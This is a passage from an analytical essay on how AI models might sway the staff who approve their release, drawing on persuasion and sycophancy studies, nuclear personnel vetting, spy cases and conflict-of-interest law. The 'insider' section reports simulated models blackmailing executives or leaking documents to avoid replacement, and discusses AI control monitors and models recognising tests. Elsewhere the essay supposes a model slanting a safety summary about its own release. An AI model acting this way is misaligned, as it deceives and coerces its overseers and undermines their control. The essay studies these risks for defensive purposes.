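In another of their experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one that overstated the answer by about 25 percentage points. They again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's. With the biased algorithm, their estimates went from an average of 0.6 points too high to 2.7, and in a longer follow-up with new participants the bias reached 5 points. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

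Afterward, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. But Glickman and Sharot converted the two effects to a common scale in two ways, and the effects were equal both times. Participants had noticed the accurate algorithm's influence but underrated that of the biased one, which they had no reason to trust. This is better evidence of poor self-knowledge than the writing experiments provide, because it compares the same people's reports with each algorithm's measured effect on them.

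The result also shows a limit of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that overseers record their own view before they see the system's. Mor Naaman, who worked on both the writing-assistant experiments and the interviews with writers, similarly turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This habit protects against anchoring on the case at hand, but the participants in these two experiments always answered first and still drifted, because earlier rounds had taught them the bias. A custodian who has read a model's summaries for a year may likewise apply what they learned from them about normal test results to a report that no model has processed.

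In the same experiments, people who worked with the accurate algorithm became better at judging alone, so banning custodians from using AI advice would deprive them of that benefit too.

### Flattery that passes for objectivity

The people in the dot experiment were learning from something that disagreed with them. A sycophantic model's influence is harder to notice because the model agrees with its user.

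Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often models take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the posts.

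They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. Some talked to a version instructed to treat their behavior as justified, and others to a version instructed to treat it as unjustified. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other experiment, people read a dispute from the same forum, imagined themselves as its writer and then read an AI's verdict. The effect on their judgment of who was right was larger than in the first experiment.

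Neither version in the comparison was neutral, so part of the gap may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves, and the live experiment cannot show how much. Participants' descriptions of the models are more informative. They called the flattering version "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants called the critical version that, although the researchers had fixed both verdicts in advance. A custodian's impression that a model's assessment was impartial would be similarly weak evidence that it was.

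Experiments like these use models that researchers have deliberately slanted, so they don't show how often anything similar happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?*, the study from Anthropic and academic researchers mentioned earlier, partly answers that question by using Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. This usually arose because the model endorsed what the user already believed, and users often built further claims on each endorsement. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

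The low figure for software is encouraging for custodians, who mostly use models for technical work, but it may not apply to a release decision, which includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The study also found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions they seemed to regret in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because they depend on users revealing the problem in the chat. Users who never noticed they had been influenced would not express regret about it. The classification is also fairly rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

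### Whether warnings help

Warning custodians that a model's advice may be slanted might not protect them from its influence. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some people read such a warning before they started writing and others learned about the bias immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

Other researchers have had more success. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants play doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by checking whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI that made systematic errors advised them on 60 samples, and they then classified 25 more without it. Participants who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less, and picked up less of its bias, than those who had read that it was right 80% of the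 time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, people who received the warning and had AI support still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

The two results may differ because people who doubted the AI's diagnosis could look at the sample again and compare the colors. People writing about the death penalty could consult only their own opinion, which the suggestions may already have shifted. If that explanation is right, a warning would help a safety chief who can check a specific number much more than one who is weighing whether a result is worrying.

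Warnings can also cause people to reject good advice. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased, so they moved less toward expert opinion.

### Whether expertise helps

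A custodian would probably object that they are a trained professional, unlike the people in online surveys. Experiments on doctors are the best available test of that objection. They mostly measure automation bias, which can lead people to follow a system's bad advice or to overlook something because the system did not mention it. The safety chief's error resembles the second kind, since the summary gave no reason to look further.

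*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate and wrote the suggestions themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real product would mislead doctors.

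Two other reviews report similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below its usual level. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a modern language model gave them faulty diagnostic advice.

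Knowledge of AI may protect people more than knowledge of the subject alone. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Custodians at AI companies belong in the last group, which counts in their favor. But the participants were members of the public, and none had helped build the system advising them.

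These studies of professionals record whether people followed bad advice, but the accounts of them do not include what the doctors thought about their own susceptibility. Experts may be easier to protect and more honest with themselves than the writers and dot-counters were, or their expertise may make them more confident in a judgment that has already shifted.

### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. The psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described it in 2002. They explained several common biases to people and asked how much each one affected them and others. People generally rated themselves as less biased than the average person. When the researchers then told them that most people overrate themselves in this way, most still stood by their answers.

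Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive or a moment when they gave in to pressure. When they find neither, they conclude that they were fair. They search sincerely, but most biases act before a person is aware of having an opinion, so introspection reveals only the reasons that support it. Doctors reason similarly about gifts from drug companies, as a later section describes.

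The AI experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly. To do that, researchers would need to ask people how much an AI had influenced them and how much it had influenced others, then compare both answers with the measured effect. Participants in the writing-assistant studies mainly answered questions about themselves.

A sincere denial of influence is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a slanted summary has moved half of the custodians who read it, and that 80% of those it moved say it did not affect them, as do 95% of those it did not move. When a custodian denies being affected, the chance that the summary moved them falls only from 50% to about 46%. An admission raises it to 80%. Asking custodians whether a model has influenced them is therefore still worthwhile, as long as nobody treats a denial as proof that it has not.

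### How far the findings apply to custodians

None of these experiments tested the people who approve frontier models. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but their participants were volunteers from online survey sites. Most participants in the other experiments were also laypeople or students, and had little to lose by being wrong.

Custodians may be harder to move than the participants in these experiments, because they know the subject, have colleagues who may disagree, and will have to answer for the outcome. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among listeners who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The persuasion experiments also used models explicitly told to persuade, and 86% of the full sentences written by the assistant in the 2023 writing experiment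 supported the intended view. A model summarizing a safety report has no such instruction, and any slant would probably be milder.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants used an AI for minutes, while custodians and their staff may use one every day for months. In the face and dot experiments, the drift grew with each block of trials. Custodians also have less chance to learn from their mistakes, because release decisions are rare and often have no clear right answer, even afterward.

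The radiologists are probably the closest comparison to the safety chief, because they were trained people making consequential judgments with a machine's suggestion to consider. But they could have checked the suggestion against the whole mammogram on their screen in a minute or two, while the safety chief would have to read 300 pages. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

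## Vetting and monitoring people in positions of trust

For decades, governments have checked whether the people who handle nuclear weapons and state secrets are still fit to do so. Commanders and security officials examine records, watch behavior and ask colleagues, instead of relying on what those people say about themselves. An AI company could use some of these methods to protect its release decisions, although their designers were mostly worried about drunkenness, debt, illness and espionage.

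### The nuclear Personnel Reliability Program

The US military runs a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets out the procedure.

Commanders first decide which jobs the program covers, based on what someone in each job could do. Missile crews, pilots of nuclear-armed aircraft and people who handle launch codes hold "critical" positions. Crane operators who move the weapons, and many of the guards who control access to them, hold "controlled" positions because they have access but lack the technical knowledge to misuse it. The program doesn't cover clerks and cooks without access. It covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), an audit for Congress. Another 36,464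 Air Force security staff were in a separate program with the same essential requirements.

Before anyone starts work with nuclear weapons, a certifying official, usually the unit's commander, judges whether they are reliable. The official checks that they have a recent security investigation, reads their personnel file and interviews them. Candidates also take drug tests, and medical staff review their health records. Some people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph (lie detector) examinations (ClearanceJobs, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained*, 2025). Candidates need sound judgment, emotional stability and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

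To address the problem of who screens the screeners, the program has a senior reviewing official screen each certifying official before they take up the role. But the reviewing official doesn't have to hold a position in the program, so the chain can end with someone nobody has screened under the program's rules.

A clean record at certification is a poor guide to someone's reliability years later, so certifying officials must keep observing the people they have certified. They draw on what supervisors and coworkers notice, and everyone in the program has a duty to report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. If someone has gone unobserved for a while, the official can interview them again, call a previous supervisor or check their credit and criminal records.

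An official with doubts about someone can suspend them before proving anything. A suspension takes the person off nuclear duties without starting the process of expelling them. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it to a year. Some suspensions follow misconduct, such as a drunken fight, but others have causes that are nobody's fault, such as a new prescription or a period of stress. Sometimes the official never learns the cause. If someone has confidentially reported being sexually assaulted, for example, the medical adviser can recommend a suspension without revealing the assault.

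Expelling someone from the program, called decertification, takes more work. The certifying official must give the person written reasons within 15 working days, and the reviewing official must examine every case. Officials can later request reinstatement if the reason for decertification no longer applies.

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program*, a similar scheme for people with access to nuclear materials and explosive devices, screens for those whose judgment and reliability "may be impaired" by illness, alcohol or drugs. Someone can be impaired without being disloyal or knowing that anything has changed, so in this respect the reliability programs are a closer model for AI custodians than screening for spies.

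### Whom the program removes and whom it misses

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the program's annual figures. In 1975, officials decertified 5,128 of 119,625 people, or 4.3%. The rate reached 5.0% in 1978 and fell to 2.9% (1,900 of 66,510) by 1990. Abrams argues that it fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy in 1981. Over the whole period, drug abuse accounted for 30% of removals, unreliable character traits for 20% and poor attitude for 15%; undue influence was not one of the categories.

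These rates don't show how well the program works, because they count only the people whom commanders caught. Abrams also describes two men whom they missed at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, both certified by the program. In January 1989 a Marine guard shot himself after behaving unusually for weeks, including talking of suicide and claiming to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. A year later, according to the official account, a submarine missile technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk before killing himself. People knew that the technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

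Coworkers often notice such signs but don't report them. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) lists several reasons, including loyalty to peers, fear of retaliation and worry that a coworker will lose their job. A blameless suspension should ease the worry about job loss, provided people believe that suspended coworkers return to their jobs.

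Commanders also excluded people who could have stayed or returned sooner. GAO reports that in early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom the program had previously removed or turned down, and found that 2,628 of them (83%) could regain eligibility. Some of the exclusions may have been sound at the time, such as those for an injury that later healed, so the 83% is not an error rate. Others may have involved rules that the military had since dropped, including one about the effects of hypnosis.

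People can also come to treat passing checks as the goal. Reviews in 2014 found that frequent and intrusive inspections had left nuclear units more focused on preparing for inspections than on making sure their people were reliable.

### Clearance rules on foreign influence

Officials and contractors who need access to US secrets go through a separate assessment for a security clearance. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) cover a person's allegiance to the United States under one heading and their exposure to foreign influence under another.

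Assessors can refuse a clearance to a loyal analyst who has done nothing wrong. If the analyst has a brother in a country whose spies target Americans, for example, someone could use the brother to manipulate or pressure the analyst. A large business interest abroad or a shared home with someone who has risky ties can raise the same concern. Assessors consider how likely the analyst is to face a choice between the two countries' interests, and they count deep, long-standing relationships in the United States in the analyst's favor. They resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, so they refuse clearances to some people who pose no threat.

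An AI company could use the same distinction. It can ask how much a custodian has relied on a model without accusing them of favoring it.

The guidelines also give people a reason to be open about their ties. Someone can lose a clearance just for failing to report a foreign contact when the rules require it. If worrying information emerges about a person who already has a clearance, assessors consider whether the person volunteered it.

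Checks at the time of hiring would miss most people who later become spies. Lang reports that of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying, all but one seem to have joined the government without bad intentions. Their debts, grievances or divided loyalties developed later. People with top secret clearances were reinvestigated every five years, but in between, officials relied mainly on them to report their own troubles. Some convicted spies said they had seen this as a five-year opportunity to misbehave. The government has since moved toward continuous vetting, which includes automated checks of criminal, financial and other records between investigations.

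AI custodians need continuous checks even more, because the model that may influence them usually doesn't exist when the company hires them.

### Why most of the people a test flags may be innocent

Even a fairly accurate test for compromised judgment would flag many sound people if compromise is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 custodians are compromised, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It flags 40 compromised custodians and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of the people it flags are compromised. It also misses the other 10 compromised custodians.

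A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If the 135 custodians who failed the first test take an equally accurate second one, it flags 32 compromised custodians and about 10 sound ones, so about 77% of those who fail both tests are compromised. But the company now misses 18 of the 50 compromised custodians instead of 10.

Spies are much rarer than 5% of employees, so screening for them produces more false alarms for each spy caught. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses the example of a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that includes 10 spies. It assumes a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect, and calculates the results for two settings of the test.

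| Setting | Result | Spies | Nonspies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Set to limit false alarms | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

The first setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches, while the second lets eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that polygraphs might still deter spying or prompt confessions, because people believe they work. Neither benefit applies to influence that a custodian hasn't noticed.

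The council also pointed out that screening questions are vaguer than questions about a particular crime. Someone asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may not know whether the honest answer is yes or no. "Has the model affected your judgment?" would be even harder to answer.

The council advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead to a detailed investigation, not directly to action against the employee. AI companies should treat tests of their custodians the same way. In the example of 1,000 custodians, a flag raises the chance that someone is compromised from 5% to 30%. That is far too low to justify firing them, but it may be a good reason to have someone else decide an irreversible case. The accuracy a test needs depends on what happens to the people it flags, so imperfect tests are more useful if those people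 are suspended without blame.

### Two spies whose work was to be trusted

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. According to well-known accounts, his work at FBI headquarters in the late 1980s included a study of possible Soviet spies inside the bureau, when he was one himself. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), an investigation by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, confirms that he gave the KGB an FBI report on that subject.

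In 1999, Hanssen came across information in the FBI's computer system about its ongoing hunt for a Russian spy. He was the spy, but the investigators suspected a CIA officer. Hanssen also searched the system for his own name and address. The system could log such searches, but the FBI checked the logs only after an allegation, and it had not taken any allegation against him seriously. In 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home, but the supervisor dismissed the concern. In 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen had one background reinvestigation and no polygraph.

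The inspector general found that the FBI was reluctant to consider that the leak might come from inside the FBI. In its search for the spy, it did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees before late 2000, despite information suggesting that the spy might be one. Some senior managers doubted the case against the CIA officer but deferred to the investigators below them.

An AI company would risk a similar failure if it asked a model to find out whether that same model had influenced the staff. The company can keep complete logs of what the model told staff, but like the FBI's records, the logs will help only if someone reads them without waiting for an accusation.

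Ana Montes is the exception in Lang's figures. She was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba. She briefed senior officials and contributed to a 1998 Pentagon assessment that Cuba no longer posed a significant military threat to the United States. She passed a polygraph in 1994. Two years later a colleague reported a suspicion about her, and an investigator interviewed her but took it no further. In 2000 the investigator learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent and remembered the interview. The FBI arrested Montes in September 2001.

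Analysts with no ties to Havana also concluded that Cuba's military was weak, since it had shrunk after Soviet aid ended. Officials could not have caught Montes by looking for an obviously false conclusion, and it is hard to tell how much she changed the assessment. Once they knew she was a spy, they could no longer count her agreement as evidence, even where she was right. A company that discovered a slant in a model's summaries would likewise have to review every decision that relied on them, so it would need a record of which decisions did.

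### How vetting can remove a dissenter

People can also use suspicion of influence to get rid of an opponent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired a committee of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a board held a hearing the following spring on whether to restore it.

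The board found Oppenheimer loyal, but two of its members recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of what they called his "susceptibility to influence" and partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed them. The commission then ruled against him by four votes to one. It cited his character and associations and denied that his opinions about the bomb had influenced its decision.

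Some of the concerns were real. Oppenheimer had close ties to members of the Communist Party, and he admitted that he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union during the war. However, officials had known about much of this when they cleared him in 1947. The hearing was also unfair, because the FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers and the lawyers could not see some of the evidence. In December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

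Judging people's exposure to influence separately from their loyalty avoids accusing them of treason, but it also makes it easier to build a case against them. Oppenheimer's opponents did not have to show that he had done anything for the Soviet Union, and he had no way to prove that he was not susceptible to influence.

A custodian who wants to halt a profitable model could end up in the same position. Colleagues could claim that concern for the model's welfare had clouded the custodian's judgment, or that an alarming AI-written report had. Either claim might be true, so a company cannot simply forbid people to raise them. It can decide in advance which kinds of exposure require someone to stand down, and apply the rule equally to those who favor a release. Someone with no stake in the outcome should make the call. The company could also publish how often custodians on each side stand down,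 though with so few decisions a bias would take years to show. (A later section describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff.)

An ordinary standard can have this effect without anyone intending it. One example is the requirement that people have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. That requirement makes some sense for missile crews, who have to carry out lawful orders. But an AI company that required a positive attitude toward its models would screen out the people most likely to object to a release.

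### The president is not covered

In 1973, Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force was training to launch nuclear missiles when he asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The military checked the stability of people in his job, and he wanted to know what checks applied to the person giving the order. The Air Force decided he did not need to know, removed him from training, and eventually discharged him.

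The Department of Defense does not list the president among the positions in its reliability program. The clearance guidelines explicitly exclude the president and vice president, along with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges whom the president appoints. One reason is that security officials could overrule an election if they could refuse a president clearance. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to transfer power away from a president who is unable to serve. But they would have to recognize the problem and agree on it, while a president might have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch.

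The military screens the people who carry out a nuclear launch order much more closely than the president, the only person who can give it. A missile crew also works under the two-person rule, which a later section covers, but nobody has to approve the president's order. The heads of AI companies cannot claim the same exemption, because voters did not elect them.

### What AI companies can borrow

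Custodians could report their exposure to a model, much as people with security clearances report foreign contacts. In the invented case, the safety chief would state before a ruling how often they had used the new model, what they had used it for and whether they had read its summary of the safety report. Such reports would probably be more reliable than custodians' answers about whether the model had influenced them, because people generally know whether they have used a model, and the company can check their answers against its logs.

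The company could also let custodians step aside from a ruling without blame. A safety chief who had read the summary would leave this ruling to a deputy who had read only the full report, then return for the next one. Nobody would need to show that the summary had changed the chief's mind. This requires a qualified deputy who has kept away from the model, so the company would have to choose one months ahead. Another drawback is that the deputy may know less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

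Vetting and monitoring should cover people according to what they can do, as they do for nuclear weapons. They should include the tester who decides which result goes on page one, the engineer who maintains the evaluation software, the chief executive and the board. A junior tester cannot order a chief executive to stand down, so the board or someone outside the company would need that power.

Some older methods will not work, because a model that influences people through its ordinary work has no foreign handler for investigators to trace. The threat of punishment could still deter custodians from hiding how much they use the model.

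A bigger difference is that almost everyone at an AI company is exposed. Coworkers can notice a change in a missile technician because they have not changed themselves. If a whole safety team uses the same model every day, its members may shift together, and the person who seems odd may be the one who has not changed. Widespread compromise also makes a positive test result more reliable. If half of the custodians are compromised, about 89% of the people the same test flags are compromised. But the company may then have few sound people left to replace them.

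### Treating AI models as insiders

Some researchers propose applying insider-threat methods to the models themselves. CISA's definition of an insider covers only people, but a model that can read a company's files and change its code has similar access. In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where some of them blackmailed executives or leaked documents to avoid being replaced or to pursue a goal the company had abandoned. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, developed a related approach called AI control, which uses safeguards meant to work even if a capable model is trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker but more trusted model can check the capable model's work and pass the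 most suspicious parts to people.

In some ways, a model is easier to vet than a person. A company can run it through thousands of staged temptations, read every message it sends and go back to an earlier version. But a model may recognize that it is being tested, and using one copy to watch another adds little protection. The National Research Council imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees, most of whom were loyal and could notice something wrong. If a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, they all share any flaw in it.

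Insider controls for models also tend to focus on actions such as copying files or altering code. A model could describe a worrying result as "within the expected range" in a summary without taking any forbidden action, and the summary would pass most of these checks. To catch such a summary, monitors would have to treat what a model writes for custodians as a sensitive action and compare it with the original evidence.

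## Rules on conflicts of interest and undue influence

Conflict-of-interest rules depend on a person's situation, so nobody has to prove that the person's judgment has shifted. A conflict of interest is a private interest or tie that could sway someone who owes an impartial decision. For example, a US federal judge who owns a single share in a company may not hear a lawsuit against it, even if the judge is plainly honest and the share is worth $20. Unlike vetting programs, conflict rules don't require anyone to establish whether a particular person is still reliable, which is a great advantage when even that person doesn't know.

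The rules also remove many people who would have judged fairly. If owning shares would sway one judge in ten, a rule against it takes ten judges off their cases for every biased ruling it prevents. This does little harm if other judges are free to take the cases, but it would do more harm than good if those ten were the only people able to decide them.

### From disclosure to disqualification

Disclosure is the weakest tool. The person tells others about the interest but still makes the decision, and the audience has to work out how far to discount it. Recusal means withdrawing from the decision while keeping the interest. It usually relies on people to recognize their own conflicts, and it fails if they keep discussing the case with whoever takes over. Divestment means getting rid of the interest, normally by selling it, so that the person may decide. It can be expensive, and some stakes,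 such as shares in a private company, are hard to sell quickly. Disqualification is the strongest tool, because someone else removes the person from the decision whether or not they agree.

If the safety chief in the invented case owned shares in the company, the chief could declare the shares in the release file, sell them, or leave the ruling to a deputy. If the chief did none of these, the board could reassign the ruling. But the deputy probably owns shares too, so recusal might not remove the conflict.

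### Legal tests for officials and judges

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, so an adviser can break the law without signing anything.

A prosecutor does not have to show that the interest changed the advice. The Supreme Court explained why in a 1961 case under an earlier version of the law. Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of an investment bank, had advised the government part-time on a contract for a power plant, and his bank was likely to arrange the financing. The Court did not find that Wenzell was corrupt, but it still refused to enforce the contract, reasoning that the law is aimed at conduct that tempts people to be dishonest as well as dishonesty itself.

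Federal judges are subject to section 455 of the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, which is stricter about money and also covers much more.

| | Executive branch officials (section 208) | Federal judges (section 455) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests that count | Any interest in the matter, unless a regulation exempts it as too remote or minor | Any ownership stake in a party, "however small", with exceptions such as most mutual funds |
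| Whose interests count | The official, a spouse, minor children, business partners, outside employers and prospective employers | The judge, a spouse and minor children at home, plus some interests of other close relatives |
| Other grounds | None | Personal bias, earlier involvement in the case, private knowledge of disputed facts, or any reasonable doubt about impartiality |
| Who can excuse the conflict | The official who appointed the person, in writing and in advance | The parties, but only if the sole problem is reasonable doubt about impartiality |

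Judges must also keep themselves informed about their own finances, so they can't avoid the rule by not checking. If a judge discovers a stake after spending substantial time on a case, the judge may sometimes sell it and stay on the case, but not if the outcome could substantially affect the stake's value.

### Probable bias in *Caperton v. Massey*

The leading case on conflicts of interest that the rules don't list is Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal, which began as a dispute over a coal contract. In 2002 a West Virginia jury found that Massey had defrauded Hugh Caperton and his companies, and awarded them $50 million. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, knew that the state's highest court would consider an appeal. In the 2004 election for that court, he spent $3 million, more than all other supporters combined, to help Brent Benjamin, a lawyer, defeat a sitting justice. Benjamin won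 with 53.3% of the vote. He then refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), five of the nine justices held that the Constitution required Benjamin to withdraw. They considered whether, given ordinary human psychology, the probability of bias was "too high to be constitutionally tolerable". They did not question his statement that he was impartial, and nobody alleged a deal between the two men. Their decision rested on how large Blankenship's spending was compared with everyone else's, its apparent effect on the election, and its timing, since the case was already on its way to the court. The majority compared the situation to letting a man choose the judge in his own case.

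Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, objected that a "probability of bias" was too vague to guide anyone. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Roberts listed at least 40 questions that a court would have to answer to apply the ruling to other cases, and predicted that accusations of bias would multiply and damage public confidence in judges. Justice Antonin Scalia added that litigants would use such accusations as one more tactic.

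If an AI company barred anyone with "too much exposure" to a model, it would invite the same tactic. A list of triggers fixed in advance, which was suggested earlier as a safeguard for dissenters, is harder to abuse. But it leaves out anything its drafters did not foresee, and nobody drafting such a list would have included Blankenship's campaign. Section 455 deals with this by combining a list with a general test.

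The case also shows that conflict rules can remove people on both sides. One of Benjamin's colleagues withdrew after photographs emerged of him on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera while the case was pending. Another withdrew, apparently because he had publicly criticized Blankenship's role in the election. Benjamin, as acting chief justice, picked their replacements, so a judge with a conflict chose two of the four judges who sat with him. Those two voted on opposite sides. After Benjamin left the case, the West Virginia court ruled for Massey again, by four votes to one, but Caperton no longer had reason to think that Blankenship had bought the result.

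At an AI company, the chief executive who wants to release a model often appoints the safety chief who has to rule on it. *Caperton* does not apply to companies, and the majority called its facts extreme. But its reasoning suggests that someone with no wish for a particular outcome should appoint and pay the custodian, and should decide whether to dismiss them. (A later section covers the independence rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.)

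### Undue influence over a will

Courts have a similar problem of proof when someone changes a will shortly before dying, because the person who could best explain the change is dead. Undue influence over a will rarely happens in front of witnesses, so many US states accept a combination of circumstances in place of direct proof.

Suppose an elderly widow relies on her nephew to manage her money. He finds a lawyer, explains what she wants, and drives her to the appointment. Her new will leaves him the house and cuts out her daughter. In states such as California and Florida, the daughter can raise a presumption of undue influence even though she cannot show what the nephew said in the car. She does this by showing that her mother trusted and depended on him, that he took an active part in getting the will made, and that he gains a great deal from it. The burden of proof then shifts to the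 nephew, who has to show that the widow acted freely.

None of these facts is suspicious on its own, because most people trust their relatives, accept help from them and leave them property. The nephew can still win, for example by showing that the widow had planned the gift for years or that her own lawyer had advised her in private. California is stricter with people who draft a will that benefits them. If they are not close relatives, the presumption is generally conclusive, unless an independent lawyer, with no beneficiary in the room, has counseled the person making the will.

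The burden of proof decides a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Such cases are common when influence leaves little evidence, so the rule about who must prove what can matter more than witness testimony.

### A model that advises on its own release

The safety chief's situation resembles the widow's in several ways. The chief trusts the model and relies on it for daily work. The model wrote the summary that led to the approval, and the approval benefits the company that built the model, if not the model itself. By analogy, whoever wants the release would have to show that the chief decided independently, and the chief's sincere assurance would not be enough. A tester who had read all 300 pages could go through them with the chief, without the summary and with no executive present. If the chief still favored release and could explain why the worrying result did not matter, that would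 rebut the presumption of undue influence.

The analogy is weakest in identifying who benefits. A nephew gains from inheriting a house, but nobody knows whether a model gains anything from its release. If the company counts as the beneficiary, almost every release meets the condition, and the presumption becomes a general requirement for independent review. That requirement may be sensible, but it does not single out suspicious cases. The condition would also miss a model that exaggerated its own dangers, since neither the model nor the company would seem to gain from a halt.

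A custodian also has duties that the widow does not. The widow may leave her house to anyone for any reason, so a court needs only to protect her wishes. The safety chief owes a sound decision to the people the model could harm, and could decide badly even without being influenced.

Enforcement would also be harder. A disinherited daughter has a strong motive to sue, while people endangered by a release may never hear of the summary. A court can set aside a will and redistribute the property, but no one can recall a model's published weights. The burden would therefore have to shift before the release, inside the company or in front of a regulator.

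### How well the rules work

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins seen briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars more closely. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more for high estimates and kept this secret, and about $24 when they had to disclose that incentive. People who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate.

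The researchers proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect, or they may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has had fair warning. An AI company could see the same effect if it disclosed that its model had helped write a safety report. Staff might check the text less carefully, and readers would not know how much to discount it.

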